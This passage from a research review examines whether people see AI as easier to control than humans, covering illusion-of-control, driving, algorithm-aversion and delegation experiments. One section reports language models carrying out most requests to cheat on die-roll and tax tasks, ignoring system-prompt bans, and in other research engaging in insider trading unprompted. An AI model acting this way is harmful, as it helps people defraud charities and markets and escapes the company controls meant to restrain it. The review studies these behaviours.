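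Inie mostly does not report how many people gave each kind of reason, because she wanted to find the range of reasons, not measure how common each was. People may not know why they trust something, and may make up a plausible reason when a researcher asks. Her respondents had also never used the products, so their explanations show what they expected of AI in general.

### No comparison with human workers

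Neither Field nor Brauner and colleagues asked respondents how controllable a person doing the same work would be. The American survey covered only problems with AI, and Inie had people choose between AI products. Therefore, none of these results can show what share of people think machines are easier to control than humans.

Field's figure of 35% is easy to misread as a comparison between AI and people. An expert who denies that people can always turn off an AI may still think it easier to control than a dishonest trader, whom a bank may not be able to stop before the money is gone. Another expert may agree with the statement but see no difference between AI and people, because they think employers can always dismiss a bad employee.

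A fairly inexpensive survey could compare how easy people think it is to control a person and a machine. Researchers could describe one job, such as entering a broker's orders, and tell half of the respondents that a clerk does it and the other half that a program does. Respondents would then say how likely the clerk or program is to follow an instruction, how well the broker could predict its mistakes, and how soon someone would notice and correct one. They would also estimate the chance and size of a serious loss. The survey would need to ask about each part of control separately, because people may think that a program follows orders better than a clerk but that its mistakes are harder to catch.

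## Experiments on control and judged risk

Several experiments have varied how much control people have, or seem to have, and some have measured whether judged risk changes too. There is a good reason to expect that it would. A fault usually does harm only if nobody stops it in time, so the risk a person sees should depend on two estimates:

judged risk = chance of a fault × believed chance that intervention fails

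Suppose a broker's order program has a 2% chance of a serious fault each month. If the broker believes intervention works 95% of the time, he judges the risk of harm at 0.1% a month (2% × 5%). If he believes it works only half the time, he judges the risk of the same program at 1%, ten times as high.

The formula and its figures are only an illustration. People seldom judge risks by multiplying, and the formula leaves out how bad the harm would be and who would intervene. The broker might expect to stop the program himself, which is a belief about his personal control. Or he might expect the software company to stop it, which is a belief about how controllable the program is, regardless of his own ability to stop it. Most experiments have varied only what participants can do themselves.

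### Langer's lottery tickets

The best-known experiments on the feeling of control involved games of chance. In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), the psychologist Ellen Langer defined the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the odds warrant. She predicted that people would become overconfident about a game of chance if it had features of a game of skill, such as competition, choice, familiarity or involvement.

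In one experiment, participants cut cards against an opponent who seemed either confident or nervous. In another, some people chose a lottery ticket and others received one at random, and Langer then offered to buy the tickets back. *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who had chosen their tickets were twice as likely to refuse to sell. They also wanted $8.67 for a ticket, compared with $1.96 for people who had received one at random.

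Langer also ran a raffle with 26 tickets and one winner (Chodzyńska, 2020). She varied whether people chose their tickets and whether the tickets carried familiar markings. To test involvement, she had some participants deal with their ticket over several days and others do it all on the day of purchase. She then offered to exchange the ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those involved over several days, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others (Clark and Wohl, 2021).

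People may want to keep a lottery ticket they chose without believing it is more likely to win than another. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control*, point out that a person might choose a ticket because it shows a favourite football player, and then want to keep it for the same reason. People may also expect to feel worse if they give up a ticket they picked and it wins.

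Klusowski and colleagues also noticed that people who choose their own ticket can seem more confident on average even when choosing has not changed anyone's beliefs. For example, some people believe that the middle ticket of three is luckier, even after a researcher tells them that all three have equal chances. They take the middle ticket if they can choose, and say that it is more likely to win. When the researcher assigns tickets at random, most of them get a different ticket and don't say this about it.

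### Failed replications

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect of choice. According to a passage quoted in the blog post *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), Kühberger and colleagues ran four experiments to replicate Langer's result and a related one, and none succeeded. *Click‘n’Roll* used real payments to test whether apparent control over the choice of lottery, or over the event that decided its outcome, produced an illusion of control, and found no evidence that either did.

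Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 people. In the first, participants either picked three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and they won 20 cents if the computer drew one of their numbers. On a nine-point scale, the choosers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 and the others rated theirs at 5.45. In a later experiment, participants could bet up to 50 cents on a number, and choosers and non-choosers both bet 21 cents on average.

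In the last of the 17 experiments, a computer hid a $1 prize at random in one of three boxes, and participants estimated each box's chance of holding it. Only 19% of people who had just chosen a box gave unequal odds, compared with 36% of those who had received a box at random. If choice created an illusion, the people who chose should have been the most likely to give unequal odds. Monson and colleagues repeated this experiment with 3,064 people and found almost no difference between these two groups (22.0% and 22.2%). Superstitious people and those with more gambling problems were more likely to give unequal odds, whether or not they had chosen a box.

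Other studies did find an illusion of control. *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*, a meta-analysis, put the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large. But it combined several ways of inducing the illusion, so it does not show that choice alone is enough, and averages of published results tend to be too high if experiments that find no effect go unpublished. *The deployment of personal luck* (2002) found that having a choice raised people's estimates of their chance of winning.

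Another experiment from 1975 has held up better in replication. *Heads I win, tails it's chance* (Langer and Roth, 1975) tested whether the order of wins and losses affects people's belief in their own skill at a game of pure chance. People who won more often at the start thought they were better at predicting the outcome. Eben and colleagues reproduced this result online in 2022, with a smaller effect. A supervisor who happens to catch a machine's first few errors might become overconfident in much the same way.

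Klusowski and colleagues found that choice made people more confident when it really improved their chances, so a button or menu won't necessarily make people think they control a machine. If an off switch makes operators feel safer, that may be because off switches often work.

### Drivers, passengers and optimism

Most people think that bad events are less likely to happen to them than to others, which psychologists call optimistic bias. Frank McKenna (1993), in *It won't happen to me*, asked whether drivers show this bias because they are generally optimistic or because they think they can control events. A generally optimistic person should expect to avoid accidents both as a driver and as a passenger. But McKenna found that people thought their accident risk was below average mainly when they imagined driving, which fits a belief in control.

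McKenna's comparison is unusually useful because somebody is in control of the car in both cases, so only the participant's own control changes. But the belief that one is safer at the wheel is not necessarily an illusion. Most drivers cannot be safer than the typical driver, but a careful driver is right to feel less safe when a reckless friend is driving.

In a later study of 307 drivers, Doğan also found that people rated their risk differently as drivers than as passengers. Those with a greater illusion of control had been in more accidents, particularly ones in which they had played an active part. The illusion may make people drive dangerously, or bad drivers may misjudge themselves in several ways at once. *Optimum bias and traffic accident risk perception* found that drivers were most optimistic about the kinds of accident they considered controllable.

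The pattern extends beyond roads. In *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, Klein and Helweg-Larsen (2002) combined 27 independent samples and found that people who perceived more control over future events were also more optimistic about avoiding bad ones. The strength of the relationship depended on participants' nationality, whether they were students, whether they were at risk, and how researchers measured optimism.

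Perceived control often explains only a modest part of optimism bias. *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking* surveyed more than 8,600 people about COVID-19. Respondents thought they had a good deal of control over whether they caught the disease but little over how ill it would make them. They were also more optimistic about the first (0.80 standard deviations) than the second (0.35), but the difference in perceived control explained only a small part of this gap.

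In a literature review, *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates*, Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd concluded that feeling in control also seems to change how people see their own risk more than how they see other people's. In *The bright side of pessimism*, about 300 people judged either their own future or their nation's. They were optimistic about themselves and pessimistic about the country, and a difference in perceived control partly explained the contrast. An engineer who feels in control of a machine might therefore underestimate the danger to himself more than the danger to the public.

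### How safe self-driving cars have to be

A self-driving car turns its driver into a passenger, so McKenna's result suggests that people would want it to be safer than their own driving. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Peng Liu and colleagues (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept different rates of traffic deaths for either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for equal numbers of people to tolerate them. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than the current one.

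People might demand fewer faults from the car because they think nobody can correct it, but this probably doesn't explain the demand Liu and colleagues found. It could account for the size of that demand. If a driver expects to catch 95% of her own errors but thinks only 75% of the car's will be caught, she expects intervention to fail five times as often in the car. Under the formula, the car would then need to make a fifth as many errors to seem equally safe. But Liu and colleagues gave people the rate of deaths, which already excludes every crash that somebody or something prevented. Anyone who accepted that figure had no reason to adjust it for a lack of control. The survey therefore shows how much risk people will accept from a machine, which may differ from how much risk they think it poses.

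In *How safe is safe enough?*, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) investigated the reasons for such demands through three preregistered studies with 4,566 people. They attributed the demands partly to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs well, and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. A woman who believes she is twice as safe as the average driver would think she was doubling her risk by getting into a car that is only as safe as the average.

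That belief resembles the one McKenna studied, but it concerns skill as well as control. A driver could accept that the maker of a self-driving car has it completely under control and still refuse to ride in it because she thinks she would drive better. The demand for extra safety is therefore poor evidence that people think self-driving cars are hard to control.

### Automation and the balloon task

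Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, measured what people do when a machine takes over part of a risky task. Their participants inflated a balloon on a screen and earned 0.01 yuan for each pump. They could stop at any time and keep the money, but they earned nothing from a balloon that burst. The researchers counted the pumps people allowed on balloons that did not burst, and treated a higher count as more risk-taking.

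In the first experiment, 55 students inflated some balloons by pressing a key for each pump. For other balloons, they pressed the key once and the computer added a pump every 0.3 seconds until they stopped it. They averaged 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with the computer. Chen and Zhang conclude that automation reduces risk-taking, but the computer also made hesitating risky, because it kept pumping while a participant hesitated and the participant could lose the money. Stopping a little early is a sensible way to allow for this, so the students may have been responding to a real loss of control.

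The second experiment avoided this problem. The computer did all the pumping after the start, and the conditions differed only in how much say the 43 participants had in starting the pumping. After each balloon, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they had felt in control of the inflation. Chen and Zhang used this rating to measure the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the outside world.

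When the computer started the balloon at a random time, participants rated their control at 3.8 and averaged 20.5 pumps. When they started it themselves by pressing a set key at a time of their choosing, they rated their control at 4.6 and averaged 21.7 pumps, about 6% more. Their ability to stop the balloon was the same in both conditions, so starting it themselves seems to have made them slightly bolder. Participants felt most in control, at 5.1, when they could choose both the key and the time, but the number of pumps in that condition did not differ significantly from the others.

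In the third experiment, a warning flashed on the screen 20%, 50% or 80% of the time when the balloon was about halfway to bursting. The 51 participants knew in advance how likely the warning was. They averaged 32.5 pumps with the least reliable warning and 37.4 with the most reliable. Their sense of control also rose, from 3.5 to 3.9.

More reliable automation therefore raised both the sense of agency and risk-taking, whereas more automation had lowered both. But the warning was also useful information, because it appeared when the balloon had received 45% to 55% of the pumps it could take. Someone who saw it at pump 25 and understood this could safely continue to about pump 45. Participants with reliable warnings therefore had good reason to pump further, whatever their sense of agency. Chen and Zhang's analysis supports this, because the sense of agency accounted for only about a fifth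 of the effect of reliability on risk-taking.

The researchers report that the sense of agency completely explained the effect of automation in the second experiment. However, participants gave their ratings after each balloon, so inflating one to a good size and keeping the money may have made them feel more in control. The researchers also didn't ask how likely participants thought the balloon was to burst, so people might have stopped sooner because they saw more risk, or because they were less keen to gamble when they had less to do.

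Other experiments suggest that a feeling of control can change behaviour without changing judged risk. Chen and Zhang describe work by Damen, who found that people took more risks in the balloon task when their key presses took effect immediately than when the effect was delayed. Damen thought they took more risks because they saw less risk. But Karsh and colleagues found the same effect among people who had not noticed the delay and had not deliberately changed their strategy.

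People sometimes prefer the version of a machine that gives them less control. In *How does peoples’ perception of control depend on the criticality*, Chanseau, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2019) had 50 people use a household robot that either made its own decisions or followed their guidance. Participants generally felt more in control when they guided the robot, but they preferred it to carry biscuits to the living room by itself, since guiding it meant calling out each turn. They did not like the robot choosing the date of a doctor's appointment, because they felt treated like children.

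### AI in government

Citizens may feel a loss of control when AI takes over work on tax claims or bail applications from officials, even though citizens seldom decide these matters themselves. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed 1,198 people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of how the government handled taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions. In some descriptions, officials did the work. In others, AI did routine parts of it, with clear benefits. A third set mentioned the benefits but added one drawback: that the government would come to depend on the AI, that people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or that its reasoning was hard to examine.

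Participants then said how much they agreed that "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" and that anonymous forces beyond their control made decisions affecting their lives. On a seven-point scale, their sense of lost control averaged 4.14 when officials did the work and about 4.5 when beneficial AI did it. Adding any of the drawbacks raised the average to around 5.4.

The benefits of AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, even though people felt less in control, while each of the drawbacks reduced it to below the level for officials. Trust therefore did not depend only on how much control people felt. They may have thought that faster and more accurate decisions were worth a small loss of control.

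The drawbacks match the parts of controllability quite closely. A government that depends on an AI cannot easily replace it, and one that cannot examine the AI's reasoning may not notice its mistakes. The experiment therefore suggests that people care whether anyone can correct a machine. But it did not include officials with the same faults, and people might be just as alarmed by a tax office whose staff were impossible to replace, question or understand. So the results do not show that people find AI less controllable than officials.

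Wuttke and colleagues also did not ask how likely the AI was to make a harmful mistake. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of people who read about a drawback wanted the state to use less AI. This is a judgement about policy, which someone could reach because they object to unaccountable decisions, even if they expect most of them to be correct.

### Automated decisions that seem less risky

*In AI we trust?* (Theo Araujo and colleagues, 2020) measured how risky people in the Netherlands considered decisions in the media, health care and justice. The researchers told them that either human experts or AI had made the decisions. *Application of artificial intelligence* (Klein, Depping and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants saw less risk in the AI than in the experts when a decision had a high impact, but saw no difference for low-impact decisions or across all scenarios combined.

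This seems to contradict McKenna, whose work implies that people should feel less safe when a machine takes over an important decision. But a patient or defendant already has little control over an expert's decision, so they lose little control when AI replaces the expert, and may only ask which of the two is more likely to be wrong. Participants might have thought the AI was fairer, better informed or more likely to follow its rules. Any of these beliefs could explain the result, so the result does not show that they thought the AI was easier to control than the expert.

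Klein and colleagues ran a related experiment with 221 people in Germany, who imagined applying for a job at a company whose software either sent the best applicant a contract or invited the best three to an interview. The difference in perceived risk between the two versions could have been due to chance. Software made the decision in both, so the experiment could not show whether people would see more or less risk in a human recruiter.

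Their second experiment is more relevant to controllability. Participants read about software that evaluated employees' performance, and were told either that an experienced manager would check and correct its assessments or that nobody would. The check did not increase trust, which averaged 4.09 with it and 4.25 without it. In a version about assigning work, trust was slightly higher when an expert approved the software's choices, but this difference, like the first, could have been due to chance.

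Klein and colleagues told all participants that the software was intelligent, reliable and transparent. Participants who believed this had little reason to value a manager's corrections. If the chance of a fault is 2%, raising the success rate of intervention from 50% to 95% cuts the risk by 0.9 percentage points, but if the chance is 0.1%, it cuts the risk by less than 0.05 points. The result therefore doesn't establish that people don't care whether anybody can correct a machine. The researchers might have found a clear effect if they had described the software as unreliable.

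### Personal control and control by someone else

People tend to see more risk when they hand over personal control, but believing that someone can control the machine gives them a reason to see less. These effects are compatible. Suppose a woman thinks she has a 2% chance of making a dangerous error on a long drive, and that she would correct it 95% of the time. She judges her risk at 0.1%. If she rides in a self-driving car with the same chance of an error, and believes nobody could correct it, she judges the risk at 2%. But if she believes the car's safety systems would correct 99% of errors, she judges it at 0.02% and feels safer than when she was driving.

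The car's designers might feel safe for a different reason. They can test the car, change its software and recall it, which gives them some personal control that passengers lack. If designers and passengers disagree about the danger, the cause could be this difference in control rather than a general belief about machines.

The experiments differ in how well they separate the two kinds of control:

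| Comparison | Participants' own control | Control by someone else | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenna: driving or being driven | Greater when driving | A person drove either way | Judged risk |
| Liu and colleagues: human-driven or self-driving vehicles | Less in a self-driving vehicle | Not specified | Acceptable risk |
| Chen and Zhang: who starts the balloon | Felt greater when participants started it | None in either case | Risk-taking |
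| Wuttke and colleagues: AI with or without a drawback | Felt smaller with a drawback | Also smaller with some drawbacks | Trust and felt control |
| Klein and colleagues: with or without a manager's check | The same | Greater with the check | Trust |

McKenna isolated personal control and measured judged risk. Klein and colleagues isolated control by someone else, but measured only trust and found no effect. The evidence that handing over control raises judged risk is therefore much better than the evidence that another person's control over a machine lowers it. None of these experiments tests the second idea well, though it is plausible and fits Field's survey, in which experts who thought people could always turn off AIs also tended to think that others overstate the risks.

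Research on human-like machines comes closer to testing whether a machine seems safer because it is not a person. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people use an AI system for financial advice and varied how human its design seemed. Overall, people who found the adviser more human-like trusted it more, and through that trust saw less risk in following its advice. Among people who knew a lot about finance, however, a more human-like adviser seemed riskier. These results do not fit a simple belief that machines are safer than people, but the researchers did not ask how controllable the adviser seemed.

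Reani and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Kim and McGill, who put human eyes on gambling machines. The eyes made gambling seem riskier to people who felt they had little power at the time, and less risky to people who felt they had a lot. People who feel powerful may expect to get their way with other people, and therefore with a machine that resembles a person. Those who feel powerless may be more comfortable with a machine that does not seem to have a will of its own.

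## Experiments that compare human and machine delegates

Some experiments let people choose between a human delegate and a machine, while others give both delegates the same instructions and compare what they do. Someone who thinks machines are easier to control than people should be more willing to delegate a task to a machine if the two delegates are otherwise alike, but they rarely are. People may choose a machine because they think it will do the job better or because they want to avoid blame, so their choices are weak evidence of what they believe about control unless the researchers also ask them about it.

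### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even if the algorithms do better than people. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported nearly the opposite, that people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's. They called this algorithm appreciation.

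*Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Hendriks Vettehen and Bosse, 2025) explains part of this conflict by noting that people are often willing to rely on an algorithm if they have not seen it fail, as in the research by Logg and colleagues. It is less clear why visible mistakes matter so much. People may expect a human forecaster to learn from a mistake and an algorithm to repeat it, which would be a belief about how easy each is to correct. They may instead have expected the algorithm to be almost perfect. Asking people to choose between two forecasters cannot show which explanation is right.

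Schaap and colleagues report that Castelo and colleagues found more aversion to algorithms in subjective tasks, which depend on taste or emotion, than in objective ones such as predicting the stock market. In some experiments, participants learned more about the human than about the algorithm, which favoured the human. Others relied on stated preferences, but Himmelstein and Budescu found that a stated preference for human advice did not predict whether people used it. By 2025 several papers, including a meta-analysis by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, had led researchers to question whether people have any default aversion to algorithms.

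Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2018 that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A slight change gives them little real control. If a forecast is 10 points too high and the user can move it by up to 2, at least 8 points of error remain, and moving it the wrong way increases the error. The finding suggests that people value even a small amount of personal control, but it does not show that they think an algorithm is easier to control than a human forecaster, whose advice they could presumably adjust too.

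### Control weighed against better results

Schaap and colleagues tested how much people value having the final say compared with getting better results. In three experiments, participants compared an algorithm with a human expert. For each delegate, the researchers varied how good the results were likely to be and whether the participant could approve the decision or the delegate would carry it out automatically.

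Participants in one experiment imagined investing part of their income for an expected profit of 3% or 21%. In another, they imagined using a dating service that matched people with 75% or 95% accuracy. In the remaining experiment, participants received £1 of real money to invest, and those with the final say could cancel the investment and keep the pound. Everyone rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

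The table shows how much of the variation in these ratings came from differences in expected results and in control. Each cell gives the figure for the algorithm, then the expert.

| Experiment | Participants | Expected results | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 211 | 26%, 20% | 1%, 2% |
| Investment of £1 | 210 | 25%, 21% | Under 1% for both |
| Imagined dating service | 210 | 10%, 8% | 15%, 13% |

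The paper's abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but these samples add up to 631.

When investing, people mostly chose whichever delegate promised the larger profit, whether or not they would have the final say. With real money, having the final say had no detectable effect on their choice, but only £1 was at stake, and people might care more about it with their savings. In the dating experiment, they cared more about the final say than about accuracy, perhaps because other people can't judge well whom they would like to meet.

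Schaap and colleagues varied participants' personal control but did not measure how controllable the algorithm or the expert seemed. When both delegates gave the same amount of control in the dating experiment, participants leaned towards the expert, with an average rating of about 3.1. In the investment experiments, they had no clear overall preference. If people generally thought machines were easier to control, one might expect them to lean towards the algorithm. These results are only a hint, though, because the descriptions stated the likely profit or accuracy in advance, leaving participants little reason to think about which delegate would be easier to correct.

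### The risk of relying on a person

Anyone who delegates a decision gives up some control over it, and people tend to delegate less to other people than they should. In *Rise of the machines*, Candrian and Scherer (2022) investigated whether people are equally reluctant to delegate to AI. In three studies, participants preferred to delegate decisions to AI rather than to a human, especially when the decisions involved losses.

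Candrian and Scherer draw on research into social risk, the risk of depending on what another person chooses to do. People may mind losing money through a colleague's selfishness more than losing the same amount through bad luck. If they think a machine has no interests of its own, they may feel it cannot let them down in this way. That would be close to Samuel's argument that machines stay under control because they have no will.

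Social risk might also explain why people delegated more to humans when they could see how the delegate worked, while the same information made no difference for AI. Seeing a person's reasoning could reassure someone worried about that person's motives. People would not need this reassurance about a machine if they had never thought it had motives. But they may also have found the AI's process harder to follow, or already have been as willing to use it as they were going to be.

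A preference for AI over people fits the belief that machines are easier to control, but here that belief is inferred from people's choices. Social risk, the risk that a delegate will put its own interests first, is also only part of controllability, because a delegate with no interests can still make mistakes that nobody notices.

### Delegating a donation

*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments with more than 5,600 people. Participants could let a $5 donation go ahead, which would buy a mosquito net for one child, or switch to a $7 donation that would provide vitamin A to seven children. They could also delegate the choice, some to an AI and others to another participant, whose own choice the researchers would use. In the first experiment, the researchers carried out the donation for one participant in ten.

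That experiment involved 800 people, mostly students. Of those who could delegate to the AI, 17% did, compared with 6.75% of those who could delegate to a person. In the second experiment, which used samples of 894 people in Germany and 3,949 in the United States, the figures were 27.8% for the AI and 18.3% for a person. The difference was about 10 percentage points both times, although most people made the decision themselves.

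Hüholt and Szech also tested the effect of losses by asking some participants which of two donation vouchers to destroy. This made no significant difference to how often people delegated to the AI (16.2%, compared with 17.7% when choosing which donation to make). Candrian and Scherer's result for losses may therefore not apply to every kind of decision. In the donation experiment, participants had no money of their own to lose.

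People who delegated the donation could not instruct or overrule the delegate, and they would never learn what it had decided. These limits were the same for the AI and the human, so a belief that machines are easier to control probably does not explain why more people chose the AI. Hüholt and Szech asked about responsibility, the AI's capability and its mental capacities, but none of these questions measured how controllable it seemed.

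In the first experiment, 30 of the 68 participants who delegated to the AI said they did so because it would make a better decision. Only one of the 27 who delegated to a person gave this reason. Wanting to hand over responsibility was a more common reason for choosing a person (12 of 27) than for choosing the AI (13 of 68).

Hüholt and Szech suspect that the belief in a better decision was partly an excuse. In the second experiment, some participants decided about a real donation and others about a hypothetical one. When the donation was real, people delegated to the AI more often (29.7%, compared with 25.9% when it was hypothetical) and to a person less often (15.9%, compared with 20.7%).

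Participants who could delegate to the AI also rated its ability to make moral decisions higher when the donation was real (2.81 on a five-point scale) than when it was not (2.63). Participants who could delegate only to a person rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people exaggerate the machine's ability so that they can justify leaving a hard choice to it. The effect is small, but existing opinions about AI are unlikely to explain it, because the researchers assigned participants to the conditions at random. People who want to use a machine might likewise persuade themselves that it is under control, though the experiment did not test this.

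Some of the earlier studies that Hüholt and Szech review found that people blame an AI less than a human for the same wrong, and that they punish someone less for a bad outcome if that person delegated the task to a machine. A manager might therefore prefer a machine to reduce their own blame, whether or not anybody can control the machine. But people affected by a decision may prefer a human to make it, as those affected by a fictional layoff decision did.

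### Asking a machine to cheat

Köbis and colleagues studied both what people ask their delegates to do and whether the delegates do it. In their die-roll task, participants watched 10 rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60.

The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine through rules, examples or a dial, as described earlier. In a second study, 801 people took part and those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half of them did, whichever method they had. The share of honest participants was almost the same in both studies:

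| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote rules for a machine | About 75% |
| Chose examples for a machine | About 50% |
| Set a machine's goal with a dial | About 15% |

The figure for the dial depends partly on how the researchers defined honesty. Only one of the seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned the dial at random would have seemed honest about 14% of the time. But people did not choose at random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as possible, while only a sixth would have done so if they had picked randomly among the six dishonest settings.

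People asked for the most cheating when they specified the machine's behaviour least precisely. Köbis and colleagues think this is because vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong. Someone who writes a rule to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 2 must know that it is a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the method to the machine. Loose control over a delegate can therefore appeal to someone who wants to cheat.

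Vague instructions cannot fully explain the dishonesty, because people who wrote exact rules for the machine were also less honest than those who reported the rolls themselves. The researchers had not expected this. Terrucha and Köbis have since begun experiments on cooperation, with 3,200 participants planned. Participants keep full control over the rules, goals, examples or prompts they give the machine. *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm*, published by RC Trust, the research centre where Köbis works, reports that delegating itself still appeared to change what people chose.

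### How delegates responded to dishonest instructions

In another study, Köbis and colleagues had the same people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a language model. In the die-roll task, the researchers found no evidence that people asked the machine to cheat more than the human. In the tax task, they found a small difference, as participants on average wanted the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the human 85.0%.

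Human and machine delegates behaved much less alike. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 carried out 93% of the instructions to cheat fully, while people carried out 42%. The wording of the instructions does not explain the gap, because each kind of delegate also unknowingly received the instructions meant for the other. In a further test, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of the requests for full cheating, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98%.

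The tax task gives a more complicated picture of human resistance. Participants had to pay 35% of their declared income to the Red Cross, so hiding income took money from a charity. The table shows what delegates did when their instructions asked them to declare nothing:

| Delegate | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Machine | 35% | 4% | 61% |

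People and machines were equally likely to declare all the income. When they cheated, most people hid only some of it, while machines nearly always hid all of it. A dishonest employer would find machines easier to control, mainly because people hid less than the employer wanted rather than because they refused more often.

Refusing also cost the human delegates very little. They could earn a bonus of up to 50 cents in the die-roll task, or $1 in the tax task, for doing what the writer of the instructions wanted. An employee who might lose a job for refusing would probably comply more often, which would make the difference between people and machines smaller in a real office than in the experiment.

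Köbis and colleagues came close to measuring perceived controllability when they asked the people who wrote the instructions whether they expected the human or the machine to follow their intentions more closely. The paper's main results do not include the answers. In the first die-roll study, the researchers had also asked participants how much control they felt over the process and the outcome, which is a question about personal control.

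The paper reports that even after trying a machine, 74% of participants in both the die-roll and the tax task would rather do such a task themselves in future. This preference was most common among honest participants, but most of those who had asked for cheating shared it.

### When obedience increases risk

A delegate that follows every instruction is only as safe as the instructions. The amount of harm depends on how often people delegate as well as on how obedient the delegate is:

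harmful acts = tasks delegated × share of instructions that ask for harm × share of those carried out

Suppose an office delegates 1,000 reports, and 100 of them (an invented number) come with instructions to cheat fully. At the rates in the die-roll task, people would produce 42 fully dishonest reports and GPT-4 would produce 93. If GPT-4 is so cheap that the office delegates three times as much work, it would produce 279. Köbis and colleagues expect delegation to become more common as machines become easier to use, but they add that machines may leave more evidence of what people asked them to do. That evidence might deter some people from cheating.

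Köbis and colleagues tested whether an added message could make the machine refuse dishonest requests, as the company supplying it might want. They tried a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting die rolls is dishonest, and a message beginning "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes". They placed each message either in the system prompt, where a company normally puts its instructions to the model, or at the end of the user's instructions.

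GPT-4 mostly became honest regardless of which message it received or where the message appeared. The three newer models kept cheating in most cases unless the explicit ban came at the end of the user's instructions. Someone who wants to cheat is unlikely to add that ban. A company could add it automatically, but it would need to write a separate ban for each task, which is hard for a system that people use for thousands of purposes.

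The newer models were therefore harder for a company to restrain with its own message, even though they obeyed the user's request to cheat. Pope describes jailbreaks as a similar contest over who controls the model. The three newer models are old by 2026 standards.

Reporting 10 die rolls is also a very short job. The machine had only six possible answers for each roll, and anyone with the original rolls could check its work in seconds. It did not have to plan or handle situations its user had not foreseen. The experiment therefore measured whether delegates accept an instruction, but hardly tested whether people can predict, notice and correct what a machine does when it works on its own for days.

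A machine that almost always does what its user intends at each step can still be hard to control over a long task. If it does so at 99% of steps, and each step is independent of the others, it has about a 90% chance of completing 10 steps without an error and about a 13% chance of completing 200. A human delegate could make as many mistakes. In both cases, control over a long task depends on whether somebody catches the errors.

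Some machines have also caused harm without being told to. Köbis and colleagues cite research in which language models trying to make a profit engaged in insider trading on their own initiative. They also describe a ride-sharing company's algorithm that prompted drivers to relocate to create an artificial shortage and raise fares. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development compares this with a rental company's pricing tool that allegedly took part in unlawful price-fixing. The institute thinks such systems probably had only a vague instruction to pursue profit and were not told to cheat. Each may have followed its instructions, but its owner would still have had to notice what it was doing to stop it.

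## How trust in automation forms and fails

An owner who cannot watch everything a machine does has to decide how far to trust it. Since the 1980s, human factors researchers have studied this decision mostly by having people run simulated plants in which equipment sometimes fails. Their experiments measured trust, not whether people believed a machine was easy to control, but they show in some detail how people revise their opinion of a machine when it makes mistakes.

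### The pasteurisation plant

In 1987 Bonnie Muir argued that trust in machines develops much as trust between people does. Psychologists who studied close relationships thought that trust rests first on predictability, then on dependability, and finally on faith in the person. Muir expected machine operators to go through the same stages.

In *Trust in Automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) report an experiment in a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators used the automatic equipment if they trusted it and worked by hand if they did not. The more they trusted the equipment, the less they monitored it.

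Moray also ran experiments with John Lee, using a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice. Operators could leave each of its three automatic controllers on or take over by hand. *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems* (Lee and Moray, 1992) describes the first experiment, in which each participant completed 60 trials over three days. The researchers measured performance as the plant's output divided by its input.

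*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes how experimenters simulated faults by making a pump deliver more or less than its setting. With a 30% fault, a pump set to 50 might deliver about 35 or 65. The faults began on trials 26 and 40. One lasted a single trial, and the other continued through every trial of a day.

In an experiment by Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), reported in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 10 after each trial. The instructions told them to assess "the plant's performance" by its predictability, its dependability, their faith in it and their trust in it. The researchers point out that this wording may have led people to rate trust by performance alone. If so, the experiment would exaggerate how closely trust and performance are linked.

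Operators judged the plant's controllers separately. A fault in one controller did not reduce their trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

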